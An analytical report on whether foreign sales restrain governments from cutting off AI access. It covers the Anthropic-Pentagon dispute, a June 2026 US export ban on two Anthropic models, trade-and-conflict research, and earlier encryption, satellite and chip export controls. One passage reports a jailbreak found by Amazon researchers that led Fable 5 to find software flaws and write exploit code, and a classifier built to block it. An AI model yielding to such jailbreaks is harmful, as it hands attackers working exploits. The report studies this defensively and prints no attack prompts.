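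A developer that wants to protect its foreign sales may have no influence with the officials who decide. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) threatened to drop the company, to label it a "supply chain risk", and to invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to remove its safeguards. Amodei called the last two threats contradictory because they implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and that Claude was essential to it.

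Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the label. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the company seemed likely to lose billions of dollars in potential revenue. No American company had publicly received the label before, according to CTV News, and the government usually reserves it for companies tied to foreign adversaries, such as China's Huawei. The formal letter was narrower than the announcement. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department, and that Anthropic would challenge it in court.

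In this dispute the administration was willing to impose a large loss on one of the country's leading developers to get the contract terms it wanted. The sales at stake were domestic, so the case is only indirect evidence about foreign customers. But it suggests that *w* can be negative when officials want to punish a company, because they then count its losses as a benefit. The government also had other suppliers, and OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department at the height of the dispute.

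### Does trade make states less likely to fight?

For decades, political scientists have tested a broader version of the argument by asking whether countries that trade more fight less. Most of these studies count the militarised disputes between pairs of countries each year, which range from threats of force to war.

In *Economic Interdependence*, Barbieri (1996) studied pairs of countries from 1870 to 1938, using 14,341 yearly observations that included 270 disputes and 14 wars. Low to moderate trade dependence made disputes less likely, but extensive dependence made them more likely, whether or not the two countries depended on each other equally. She found no effect on wars, although 14 wars are too few to rule one out.

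In *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications* (1999), Russett and Oneal replied with data for 1950 to 1992. When they used their critics' methods on all pairs of countries, they too found no link between trade and peace. They did find a link among neighbours and pairs that included a major power, which account for most disputes, and it was stronger when they used their own preferred measures. They found no evidence that unequal trade increased conflict. The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because they cover different periods and measure dependence differently.

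Conflict also reduces trade, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. *Trade Does Promote Peace* (Hegre, Oneal and Russett, 2010) estimated both effects together and still found that trade promotes peace. *The "Peace Dividend" of International Trade* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used improvements in air freight, which politics did not cause and which helped some pairs of countries much more than others. Goods going from Lithuania to Iraq travel about 14,000 kilometres by sea but less than 3,000 by air, while Germany and Norway had less to gain because they already had a short sea route. Pairs that gained more from aviation traded more and fought less. CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, which shares an author with that study, reports that doubling trade between two countries cuts their chance of military conflict by roughly 30%.

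This is the best evidence that trade itself has a peaceful effect, and it favours Russett and Oneal's side of the dispute. But it should reassure foreign customers of AI developers much less than a 30% reduction might seem to. If two countries have a 1% chance of military conflict in a given year, doubling their trade lowers it to 0.7%. Sales of $22.6 billion would add less than 1% to American exports, which exceed $3 trillion a year, so they would not come close to doubling trade with any large partner. The studies also measure only military conflict, so their data don't cover a government that withdraws a model or threatens to.

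In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), Dale Copeland argues that states stay peaceful when they expect valuable trade to continue and become more aggressive when they expect to lose it. He examined 40 periods of crisis and war between great powers from 1790 to 1991 and judged that about 87% supported his argument. In McAllister and colleagues' roundtable, Fordham objects that all of these periods included or ended in conflict, so the sample leaves out long peaceful relationships where trade may have mattered most, such as that between Britain and the United States after 1896. Fordham still accepts that expected trade is the right measure of what a state stands to lose.

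Expectations about future AI sales could matter a great deal to a government's decision. Suppose two countries each pay American developers $1 billion this year. The first is expected to spend 50% more each year, while the second is installing its own models and is expected to halve its spending each year. Over five years, the first would pay $13.2 billion and the second $1.9 billion. A country that prepares to do without American AI protects itself against a cutoff, but it also reduces what Washington would lose by imposing one. If officials expect most foreign customers to leave eventually, they may decide to use their leverage while they still have it.

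### Why a known loss can make a threat more attractive

Two states usually know roughly how much they trade with each other before a dispute begins. Morrow (1999) shows in *How Could Trade Affect Conflict?* that the prospect of losing this trade makes the state that might start a dispute less willing to fight, but also makes the other state more willing to give in. The first effect discourages threats and the second encourages them, so theory alone does not establish which is stronger.

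The figures below are invented to show how this could happen. The home state demands a concession it values at 10. If the other country refuses, relations break down and the home state suffers a loss.

| | Little trade | Much trade |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the home state if the other country refuses | 4 | 8 |
| Chance that the other country gives in | 30% | 60% |
| Home state's expected gain from making the threat | 0.2 | 2.8 |

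More trade doubles the loss from a failed threat, but it also makes the threat more likely to succeed, which makes it more attractive overall. If the chance of success had stayed at 30%, the home state would have expected to lose 2.6 and would probably have made no threat.

As a country's hospitals and banks come to rely more on American models, its likelihood of giving in to a threatened cutoff could rise faster than the American losses from carrying it out. Greater foreign revenue might then lead to more threats but fewer actual cutoffs. Counting only cutoffs would make the US government look restrained, even though foreign customers were making concessions to avoid them.

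Morrow also describes how trade could help by giving states more ways to show, without using force, how seriously they take a dispute. A customer country could cancel one large government contract, accepting some harm to itself, to show that it was ready to cancel others. If the home state believed the signal, it might settle before either side did more damage.

### Whether a sale commits the home state to anything

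Foreign customers would be safer if the home state could make a promise that would be damaging to break. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make their intentions believable. They can tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they break their word, as when a president makes a public promise that voters would punish them for breaking. Or they can sink costs by paying for something expensive at the start, such as moving troops, which a leader who did not mean it would be less likely to do.

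Ordinary foreign sales do little to hold a government to its promises if it can stop those sales at will. They look more like tying hands than sinking costs, because they bring money in and the loss comes only if the home government breaks its word. But most of that loss falls on the developer rather than the government that made the promise, and the government can prepare for it before acting. Voters are also unlikely to punish a president for ending a foreign company's subscription.

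*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two more kinds of cost by classifying costs according to when the government incurs them and whether they depend on its later conduct. The examples in the table apply Quek's categories to AI.

| Kind of cost | When the government pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At the start, whatever happens later | A subsidy for building a data centre in the customer's country |
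| Instalment | Later, whatever happens | A binding promise to pay for that data centre's upkeep |
| Reducible | At the start, but it recovers the money by keeping its word | A deposit that a neutral bank returns in yearly parts while access continues |
| Tied-hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A penalty for cutting off access |

In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of cost made a signal more believable when the cost was high, but only reducible costs helped when it was low. The experiments cannot show how many billions a government would have to risk, but they suggest that a deposit could do more than the same amount of exposed revenue if the customer's country had a legal claim to the money after a cutoff. A $5 billion deposit returned over five years would give the home state a reason to keep supplying the customer even if it had no sympathy for the developer. This incentive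 would weaken as the bank returned the money, so the customer would need a new deposit before the old one ran out.

A working copy of a closed model on a German operator's machines would protect German customers more directly, much as a downloaded open-weight model does. Developers have a strong reason to refuse, because the copy could be stolen and reach a competitor. A data centre abroad gives the host country jobs and some bargaining power, but if the developer controls it from the United States, decisions about access are still made there.

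### Whether the condition works differently in China

For China, *L* is very small. MiniMax earned about $39 million abroad in nine months of 2025. Even if the whole Chinese industry's foreign sales were a hundred times MiniMax's, they would come to about $5 billion a year.

Beijing has accepted much larger commercial losses for political reasons. Starting in late 2020, it halted the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group, investigated the ride-hailing company Didi days after its New York listing, and tightened rules across the technology industry. Chinese technology shares lost more than $1 trillion in value. Officials softened their approach in 2022, when the wider economy was slowing, so the losses seem to have mattered to them eventually. Chinese companies can lobby too, but they have little chance of challenging a security decision in court or in an independent press.

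Revenue may matter little to a government when foreign buyers depend heavily on a product, as they do on China's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for powerful magnets. China sold only about half a billion dollars' worth abroad in 2024, so restricting exports put little revenue at risk (a small *L*). It tightened export licensing because foreign factories that could not get the materials lacked alternatives and would lose far more than China would.

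Open-weight AI models give Beijing less power to cut off foreign users, because it cannot recall downloaded copies. People abroad who use those copies are safer from a Chinese cutoff than paying users of Claude are from an American one, even though they contribute almost nothing to *L*. If Chinese developers published fewer models and sold more access through their own services, their foreign revenue would rise, and their government would be more able to cut customers off.

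## The June 2026 order that cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using two new Anthropic models, then withdrew the ban 18 days later. No other action by a home government has cut off a frontier developer's foreign customers so directly. The government knew the ban would sacrifice sales, but that did not stop it. Its reasons for lifting the ban are harder to establish.

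### From release to reversal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which Anthropic says is better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic made Fable 5 available to the public with strong safeguards, and offered Mythos 5, which had fewer, only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. Foreign organisations were already involved, and Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026) reports that 200 institutions in 15 countries had access to an earlier version, Mythos Preview.

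At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to obtain a licence before providing either model to "any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, according to the text in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

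| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Public release worldwide | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Off for all users | Off for all users |
| 26 June | Still off | Licence no longer needed for listed organisations |
| 30 June | Controls lifted; back worldwide the next day | Controls lifted; access still limited to a set of US organisations |

According to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), the 26 June list of organisations allowed to use Mythos 5 covered more than 100 US-based companies and federal agencies. Their foreign employees could use the model too. Foreign organisations had to wait longer, and when the controls ended on 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government on access for Glasswing's international partners.

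### An export control on something that never leaves the country

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The department has fairly regularly sent such letters to American companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Those letters concerned specific buyers, whereas the one to Anthropic covered every foreign person.

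The law firm Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds for the order in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power. The second is a regulation on items that might reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. Lutnick relied on it to restrict users in every country, including close allies, which Mayer Brown calls "without precedent".

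Lawyers also questioned whether using a model counts as an export. When a customer in Paris asks Claude a question, Anthropic keeps the model on its servers and sends only the answer abroad. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if the customer receives no underlying technology or source code. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked that power.

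The letter also relied on the "deemed export" rule. If a company in California shows controlled source code to a Chinese engineer in its own office, the law treats this as an export to China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers whether letting someone use a model is similar. Commerce could argue that it is, because distillation lets foreign developers train their own models on Claude's answers. The essay finds this argument weak because the rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

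On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The department lifted it a week later. The risk of losing in court, and of a ruling that would limit later orders, gave officials another reason to settle.

The department also issued the order without an interagency review. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that none was necessary (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but BIS does not need their approval to send an is-informed letter. Four members of Congress had already asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 Act sets out for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

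This procedure made lost sales less likely to restrain the government. The State Department, which deals with allied governments, had no formal opportunity to object. Anthropic's foreign customers learned of the order only when they lost access, so they could not warn officials beforehand that they might leave.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick wrote in his letter that the reason for the order was the risk of use by foreign military intelligence, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The concern arose from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, or a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

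Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed this information to officials. Kessler would not confirm that. He told the committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

Officials also blamed Anthropic's response. Bove, citing Politico, reports that the company had refused a request to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House’s export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official calling the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

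Anthropic gave a different account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that other public models could find the same minor flaws. It later tested eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and all eight could write the same exploit demonstration. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and had approved it.

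If Anthropic was right, the ban did little for security, because a Chinese intelligence officer could have used Kimi instead. But officials evidently expected a large benefit. They may also have worried less about the reported jailbreak than about a more serious one that someone might find later. Anthropic itself says it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. However, the classifier also blocked more of users' harmless programming requests.

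Lutnick's letter lifting the controls, described in Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, recorded three commitments by Anthropic:

- to look for security risks and address them;
- to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- to report malicious activity to the government.

Anthropic separately promised to give officials early access to its most capable new models for testing and to set aside computing power for government research. Lutnick kept the right to restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. These terms gave the government more influence over Anthropic's releases than it had before the ban.

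### How allies and buyers responded

The order came three days before Group of Seven (G7) leaders met in Evian, France. Diplomats told Reuters that several delegations raised access to American models with Lutnick at the opening dinner (*G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*, Reuters via Arab News, 2026). They discussed a scheme to let selected countries or companies use the models despite the ban. French President Emmanuel Macron also discussed options with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026).

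Other leaders took the order as a warning about dependence. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it was "never a good idea to have one option", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). European politicians, including the centrist Gabriel Attal and the far-right leaders Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders, called for AI that Europe controls, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). But Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, argued in *The Anthropic episode* (2026) that Europeans should not read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against them. He thought it could have been either a legitimate response to a cybersecurity problem or a disproportionate one.

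Allied governments mostly sought access instead of threatening to stop buying. The EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains and critical minerals, in the last full week of June, while the ban was in force. In early July, the European Commission was still seeking access to Mythos 5 through Glasswing and was using an OpenAI cybersecurity model in the meantime, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). A senior Emirati diplomat asked that "trusted partners" help design the controls. These governments wanted a more reliable supply of American AI, at least until they had something comparable.

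Some also began to reduce their dependence. The European Commission's July action plan on cybersecurity and AI aims to improve Europe's ability to evaluate models and to create formal ways to access advanced ones, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. In June, France's domestic intelligence agency said it was replacing software from the American company Palantir with a French product, and its German counterpart has also changed supplier. Such procurement decisions usually take longer than a few weeks, so the ban probably did not cause them.

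The German Marshall Fund expects Europe to gradually move national security data to its own systems while businesses continue to use American ones. If that happens, American developers would keep most of their European revenue. A later ban would harm European security agencies less but could still disrupt European businesses.

The research firm Gartner warned private buyers too, telling its clients that no government had previously blocked an AI model that customers were already using, and that such a block would probably happen again. A bank can respond by keeping a second supplier ready without moving any work yet. This preparation would not appear in a developer's accounts until the next dispute, when the bank could leave much faster.

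### Whether lost sales helped end the ban

There is no direct evidence that foreign revenue influenced the decision to lift the ban. In his letters of 26 and 30 June, Lutnick justified the changes by citing Anthropic's safeguards and cooperation. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* concludes that it is unclear how much competitive pressure influenced the final decision. Officials could have considered lost sales without mentioning them in a letter about national security, so the indirect evidence also matters.

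The government first restored access to Mythos 5 for American organisations that needed it for cyber defence. It restored Fable 5, which Anthropic sold to the general public around the world, last. This sequence suggests that foreign sales were not the government's first concern, since urgent concern about lost revenue would have given officials reason to restore Fable 5 earlier.

The final step fits a concern about foreign customers somewhat better. By 30 June the government had already restored Mythos 5, but only to selected American organisations. It then allowed Fable 5 to return worldwide, although it could have tried to restrict that model in the same way, perhaps by requiring Anthropic to verify its customers. But the new classifier was ready by then, and if officials thought it had solved the problem, they had no security reason to treat foreigners differently.

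Allied governments pressed for access, but officials gave them less than they asked for. The G7 delegations wanted trusted foreign partners to have access to advanced models, but the list of 26 June consisted of American organisations. Washington may still have lifted the ban on Fable 5 partly to calm its allies. If so, its concern was diplomatic, and allies that bought very little could have applied the same pressure.

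Investor pressure mainly affected Anthropic, which had filed confidentially for a stock market listing earlier that month. Kahn (2026) warned in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the order could make investors doubt whether Anthropic could stay at the frontier if the government kept singling it out. Bove pointed out that open hostility with the administration could obstruct the listing. Anthropic's need for capital therefore gave it a strong reason to accept the government's terms quickly, which strengthened the government's position.

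More than 80 cybersecurity specialists, including security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. They could argue that the ban damaged American security, and officials concerned with security would probably take that more seriously than an argument about Anthropic's income.

Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Axios that Chinese models would be an attractive back-up for some uses. But he did not think any other country was close enough to the United States in data centres or chip production to make the administration reconsider. Officials who shared that view would have expected most customers to return once the ban ended.

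An earlier American dispute suggests that commercial losses can change security policy, though slowly. In 2013, Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance drove foreign customers to look for alternatives to American technology companies. Kerry (2026), who was acting commerce secretary at the time, recalls in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* that the White House discussed its response entirely in terms of national security until he pressed it to consider the commercial damage. The Obama administration later disclosed more about its surveillance and, in 2014, added safeguards for foreigners. Kerry thinks the damage to business contributed to these changes. That damage took months to have an effect, whereas the Anthropic ban lasted less than three weeks.

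### How severe a test the ban was

The order is only weak evidence against the idea that foreign revenue restrains the government, because the foreseeable commercial cost was small. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few foreign companies could have come to rely on it. Those that had could return to Opus 4.8, which they had been using the week before.

Anthropic's accounts give a rough upper limit on the loss. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, its revenue rose 144%, from about $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion. If foreign customers provided 29.4% of second-quarter revenue, as they did over the first nine months of the year, they paid about $37 million a day.

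| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Foreign revenue in 18 average days of the second quarter | About $0.7 billion |
| American revenue in the same 18 days | About $1.6 billion |
| Increase in total revenue from the first quarter to the second | About $6.8 billion |

Even if Anthropic had lost every foreign sale for 18 days, the loss would have equalled only about a tenth of the quarter's growth. The actual loss must have been much smaller, because the order covered only two models. The accounts therefore show no clear loss, and they probably wouldn't show one even if the ban had cost Anthropic $100 million abroad.

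Later accounts also leave it unclear whether customers lost confidence. Anthropic's foreign share of revenue fell slightly in 2026, but the published figure combines the months before and after the ban. Revenue growth slowed in the third quarter, but it could have slowed without the ban.

Anthropic switched off the models for everyone, so the influence of foreign customers cannot be separated from that of Americans. American customers accounted for about $2.40 of Anthropic's revenue for every dollar from abroad, and they could complain to their representatives in Congress. Officials who wanted to end the disruption at home had a good reason to lift the ban even if they didn't care about foreign sales. A ban that left Americans' access intact would be a better test of foreign customers' influence.

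The government's hostility to Anthropic also makes the order harder to interpret. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk earlier in the year, and Dean Ball, a former adviser in the administration, said he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about security. If some officials wanted to punish the company, they would not have held back because it would lose sales. But the government soon asked OpenAI, with which it had better relations, to restrict a new model too, so hostility cannot fully explain the order.

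A stronger test would be a long ban on models that foreign businesses had used for a year, imposed on all American developers while Americans kept their access. The June order put far less revenue at risk. It shows that the government will accept a small, probably temporary loss of foreign sales when it sees a serious security threat, but a much larger loss might deter it.

### Government screening and later controls

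On 26 June, the day Commerce partly lifted the ban, OpenAI announced a limited release of its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Only customers that the administration approved would have access at first, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). OpenAI agreed to this at the government's request but said such a process should not become the "long-term default". It expected to release the model more widely within weeks.

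An executive order Trump signed on 2 June provided part of the framework. It invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release, and to work with officials to choose trusted partners for early access. Participation is voluntary, and the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing. But according to S&P Global, Kessler warned in his July testimony that BIS can restrict who receives a model if its developer does not participate. After what happened to Anthropic, refusing would be risky for a developer.

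In mid-July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was deciding which companies and organisations could use the newest models. A White House official denied that it approves private companies' releases. Both accounts appear in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of the CNBC report. Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen their own early users, often including large business customers.

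Screening before release makes the commercial cost of excluding foreigners harder to see. In June, customers lost a product they were already using, and they complained publicly. A German company that the government leaves off an initial list loses only the chance to buy early, and the developer has no earlier sales to that company to measure the loss against. A delay of a few weeks might cost the developer little. But if foreign companies always received new models months after their American competitors, they would have a stronger reason to look for another supplier.

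In November 2026, BIS published a rule on remote access to advanced chips. Suppliers need a licence to supply these chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Because the rule regulates the supply of chips, it does not depend on the disputed claim that remote access is itself an export.

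The same rule removed a control on exporting the trained parameters of some AI models. The Biden administration introduced that control in January 2025, and the Trump administration announced four months later that it would not enforce it. BIS also added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempted qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States. An American cloud company could therefore equip a data centre in Brazil more easily than a Brazilian company.

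The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) and said it still wanted the world to adopt American technology for legitimate commercial purposes. Companies have 60 days to comment on the rule, and data centres already serving the restricted customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Anthropic's foreign customers had no such notice in June, when they lost access on the evening the letter arrived.

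## Encryption, satellites and AI chips: earlier conflicts between export revenue and security

The order against Anthropic lasted 18 days and put little revenue at risk. Three other American industries have fought export controls for years with much more money at stake: encryption software in the 1990s, commercial satellites from 1999 and AI chips from 2022. In each case the government imposed or kept the controls knowing that American companies would lose foreign sales. It lifted most of the encryption controls by 2000 and part of the satellite controls in 2014. The chip controls are still in force, and the government tightened them in November 2026.

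### Encryption software in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so there are 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys as 40-bit keys. Until 1996, US law treated most encryption software as a munition. Under a 1992 agreement with the software industry, companies could easily export mass-market programs only if the keys were no longer than 40 bits. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, wanted to slow the spread of stronger encryption.

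To comply with US export rules, Netscape made two versions of its web browser, one with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for everyone else. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message from the weaker version in eight days. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, broke another 40-bit key in three and a half hours, using about 250 workstations. At that pace, searching the same share of possible 56-bit keys would have taken 26 years. But in July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

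American companies earned roughly half of their packaged-software revenue abroad. Encryption was usually one feature of a larger product, so a company could lose the sale of a whole email or database system because of a weak key. The Computer Systems Policy Project, a group of computer-company chief executives, forecast that American industry could lose as much as $60 billion in revenue and 200,000 jobs by 2000 because of the export controls. The Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, estimated in *Finding the Key* (1998) that the controls would cost the economy $35–96 billion over five years.

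The losses already incurred were much smaller than those forecast. In *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council committee estimated that existing losses were at least a few hundred million dollars a year, and it recommended loosening the controls in steps. The large forecasts depended on how fast online commerce would grow and how many buyers would insist on strong keys. Nobody could check these forecasts, because the government dropped most of the controls before the predicted losses would have occurred.

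Foreign customers had alternatives. A 1999 survey led by researchers at George Washington University found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. Free encryption software also spread abroad. The export controls did not cover printed books, so the makers of the encryption program PGP published its source code on paper in 1997, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

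One attempt at compromise probably made American products less attractive. Lotus sold foreign customers a version of its Notes software with 64-bit keys, but gave the NSA the means to recover 24 of those bits, leaving the agency only 40 to break. Lotus had announced the arrangement, but Swedish officials who used Notes learned of it only in 1997, and it caused a public dispute in Sweden.

The government loosened the controls in three steps:

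| Date | What companies could export |
|---|---|
| End of 1996 | 56-bit products for two years, if the company promised to develop key recovery, a way for officials to obtain a spare key |
| End of 1998 | 56-bit products without key recovery, and stronger ones to banks and certain other buyers in approved countries |
| January 2000 | Keys of any length to most buyers outside embargoed countries, after a one-time technical review |

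Foreign sales only partly explain this change. Companies were already warning about lost sales in 1993, but the government still went ahead with its proposal for the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption device whose spare keys two government agencies would hold. By 1999, foreign products with strong encryption were common, allied governments had declined to join an international key recovery system, and France and Germany were moving toward freer use of strong encryption. The controls therefore protected less intelligence than before, which reduced the security benefit of keeping them (*B*).

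The government was also losing in court. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued in 1995, arguing that source code is speech. A federal judge ruled for him, and a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed in May 1999. The court later withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but by then the White House had announced it would loosen the rules.

Lost sales probably influenced encryption policy most through Congress. In 1999 a bill to free encryption exports had 258 sponsors in the House of Representatives, more than half of its members. Civil liberties groups supported it, but software companies had the money and the employees in many districts to build a majority. To compensate the police for what they would lose, the administration also proposed $80 million over four years for an FBI centre to help investigators deal with encrypted evidence.

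### Commercial satellites from 1999

In the late 1990s, the Commerce Department licensed most exports of commercial communications satellites. American manufacturers often launched them on cheap Chinese rockets. In February 1996, a rocket carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral crashed in China. Loral's engineers helped review the failure, and the company passed findings to the Chinese without a licence. Many members of Congress feared that such advice would make Chinese missiles more reliable.

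In October 1998 Congress moved commercial satellites and their parts to the US Munitions List, which the State Department administers under stricter rules. From March 1999, when the change took effect, a manufacturer needed approval even to discuss technical details with a buyer or insurer in an allied country. A European company that used a single controlled American part needed US permission to launch its satellite from China. Because Congress had written the change into law, a president could not reverse it without Congress.

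Industry statistics from the period mostly measure the American share of world sales, not the foreign share of American companies' revenue. The American share fell steeply, but the size of the drop depends on what is counted. *The Economist*, in *Earthbound* (2008), reported that the American share of commercial satellite manufacturing fell from 83% in 1999 to 50%. Figures from the Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group, showed that the American share of commercial satellite exports fell from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005.

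Estimates of how much of the loss the rule caused differ even more. In *Competing for Space* (2012), the same association attributed $21 billion of lost revenue between 1999 and 2009 to the export rules, or about $2 billion a year. Commerce Department surveys that asked companies how much they had lost because of export controls produced lower figures of about $600 million a year for 2003–2006 and $1–2 billion in total for 2009–2012.

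The American share would probably have fallen even without the new rule. The late 1990s were unusually good years for American manufacturers, which built dozens of satellites for the Iridium and Globalstar telephone networks. Iridium went bankrupt in August 1999, and worldwide orders for commercial satellites slumped when the telecommunications boom ended. Meanwhile, European manufacturers were merging into larger companies.

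But some sales clearly went elsewhere because of the rule. The French-Italian manufacturer Thales Alenia Space offered a satellite that it described as free of controlled American parts, and Chinese operators bought several and launched them on Chinese rockets. However, American investigators later found that some of these satellites contained controlled components from an American supplier, and Thales stopped offering the product in 2013.

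The government kept the rule for more than fifteen years. The government was also the American space industry's largest customer, so military and intelligence orders kept the main manufacturers in business while smaller suppliers struggled. The industry could eventually argue that the rule harmed security, because the Pentagon depended on those smaller suppliers and they were losing foreign orders.

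In April 2012 the Defense and State departments told Congress that the government could move most commercial communications satellites back to the Commerce Department's list without harming national security. A law signed in January 2013 restored the president's power to move them, and the main changes took effect in November 2014. American manufacturers could again compete more easily for allied customers, but Congress kept the ban on exports to China, the market that had caused the original dispute.

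### Chip controls and Nvidia's sales to China

Nvidia designs most of the chips that companies use to train frontier models. In the year to January 2025, customers headquartered outside the United States provided 41% of its revenue, and Chinese customers alone provided 19%. Nvidia therefore had more to lose in China than Anthropic probably has in any single foreign country.

The US government first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, limiting their processing power and how fast they could exchange data. Nvidia designed slower versions just within the limits. When the government tightened the limits in October 2023, Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, with about a seventh of the raw computing speed of its leading model. For about two and a half years, the government limited the quality of the chips that China could buy. Meanwhile, Nvidia's revenue from China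 nearly tripled, from $5.79 billion in the fiscal year in which the controls began to $17.11 billion two years later, according to Bullfincher's *NVIDIA Corporation's Revenue by Region*.

Those two figures count revenue by billing location. Nvidia now counts it by the location of the customer's headquarters, which puts Chinese revenue for the year to January 2025 at $25.0 billion, almost 50% more than under the old method. The table uses the newer method, with annual figures from Nvidia's *Segment Information* and figures for the latest half-year from the company's report to July 2026.

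| Period | Total revenue | Share from outside the US | Revenue from Chinese customers | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2024 | $60.9 billion | 48% | $12.3 billion | 20% |
| Year to January 2025 | $130.5 billion | 41% | $25.0 billion | 19% |
| Year to January 2026 | $215.9 billion | 31% | $19.7 billion | 9% |
| Half-year to July 2026 | $177.8 billion | 30% | $12.4 billion | 7% |

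On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge, about a tenth of that quarter's revenue, for chips it had already made or ordered but could no longer sell there (Nvidia, 2025). It was also unable to ship $2.5 billion of H20 orders, according to Computer Weekly. Because the requirement had no transition period, Nvidia bore much of the cost at once.

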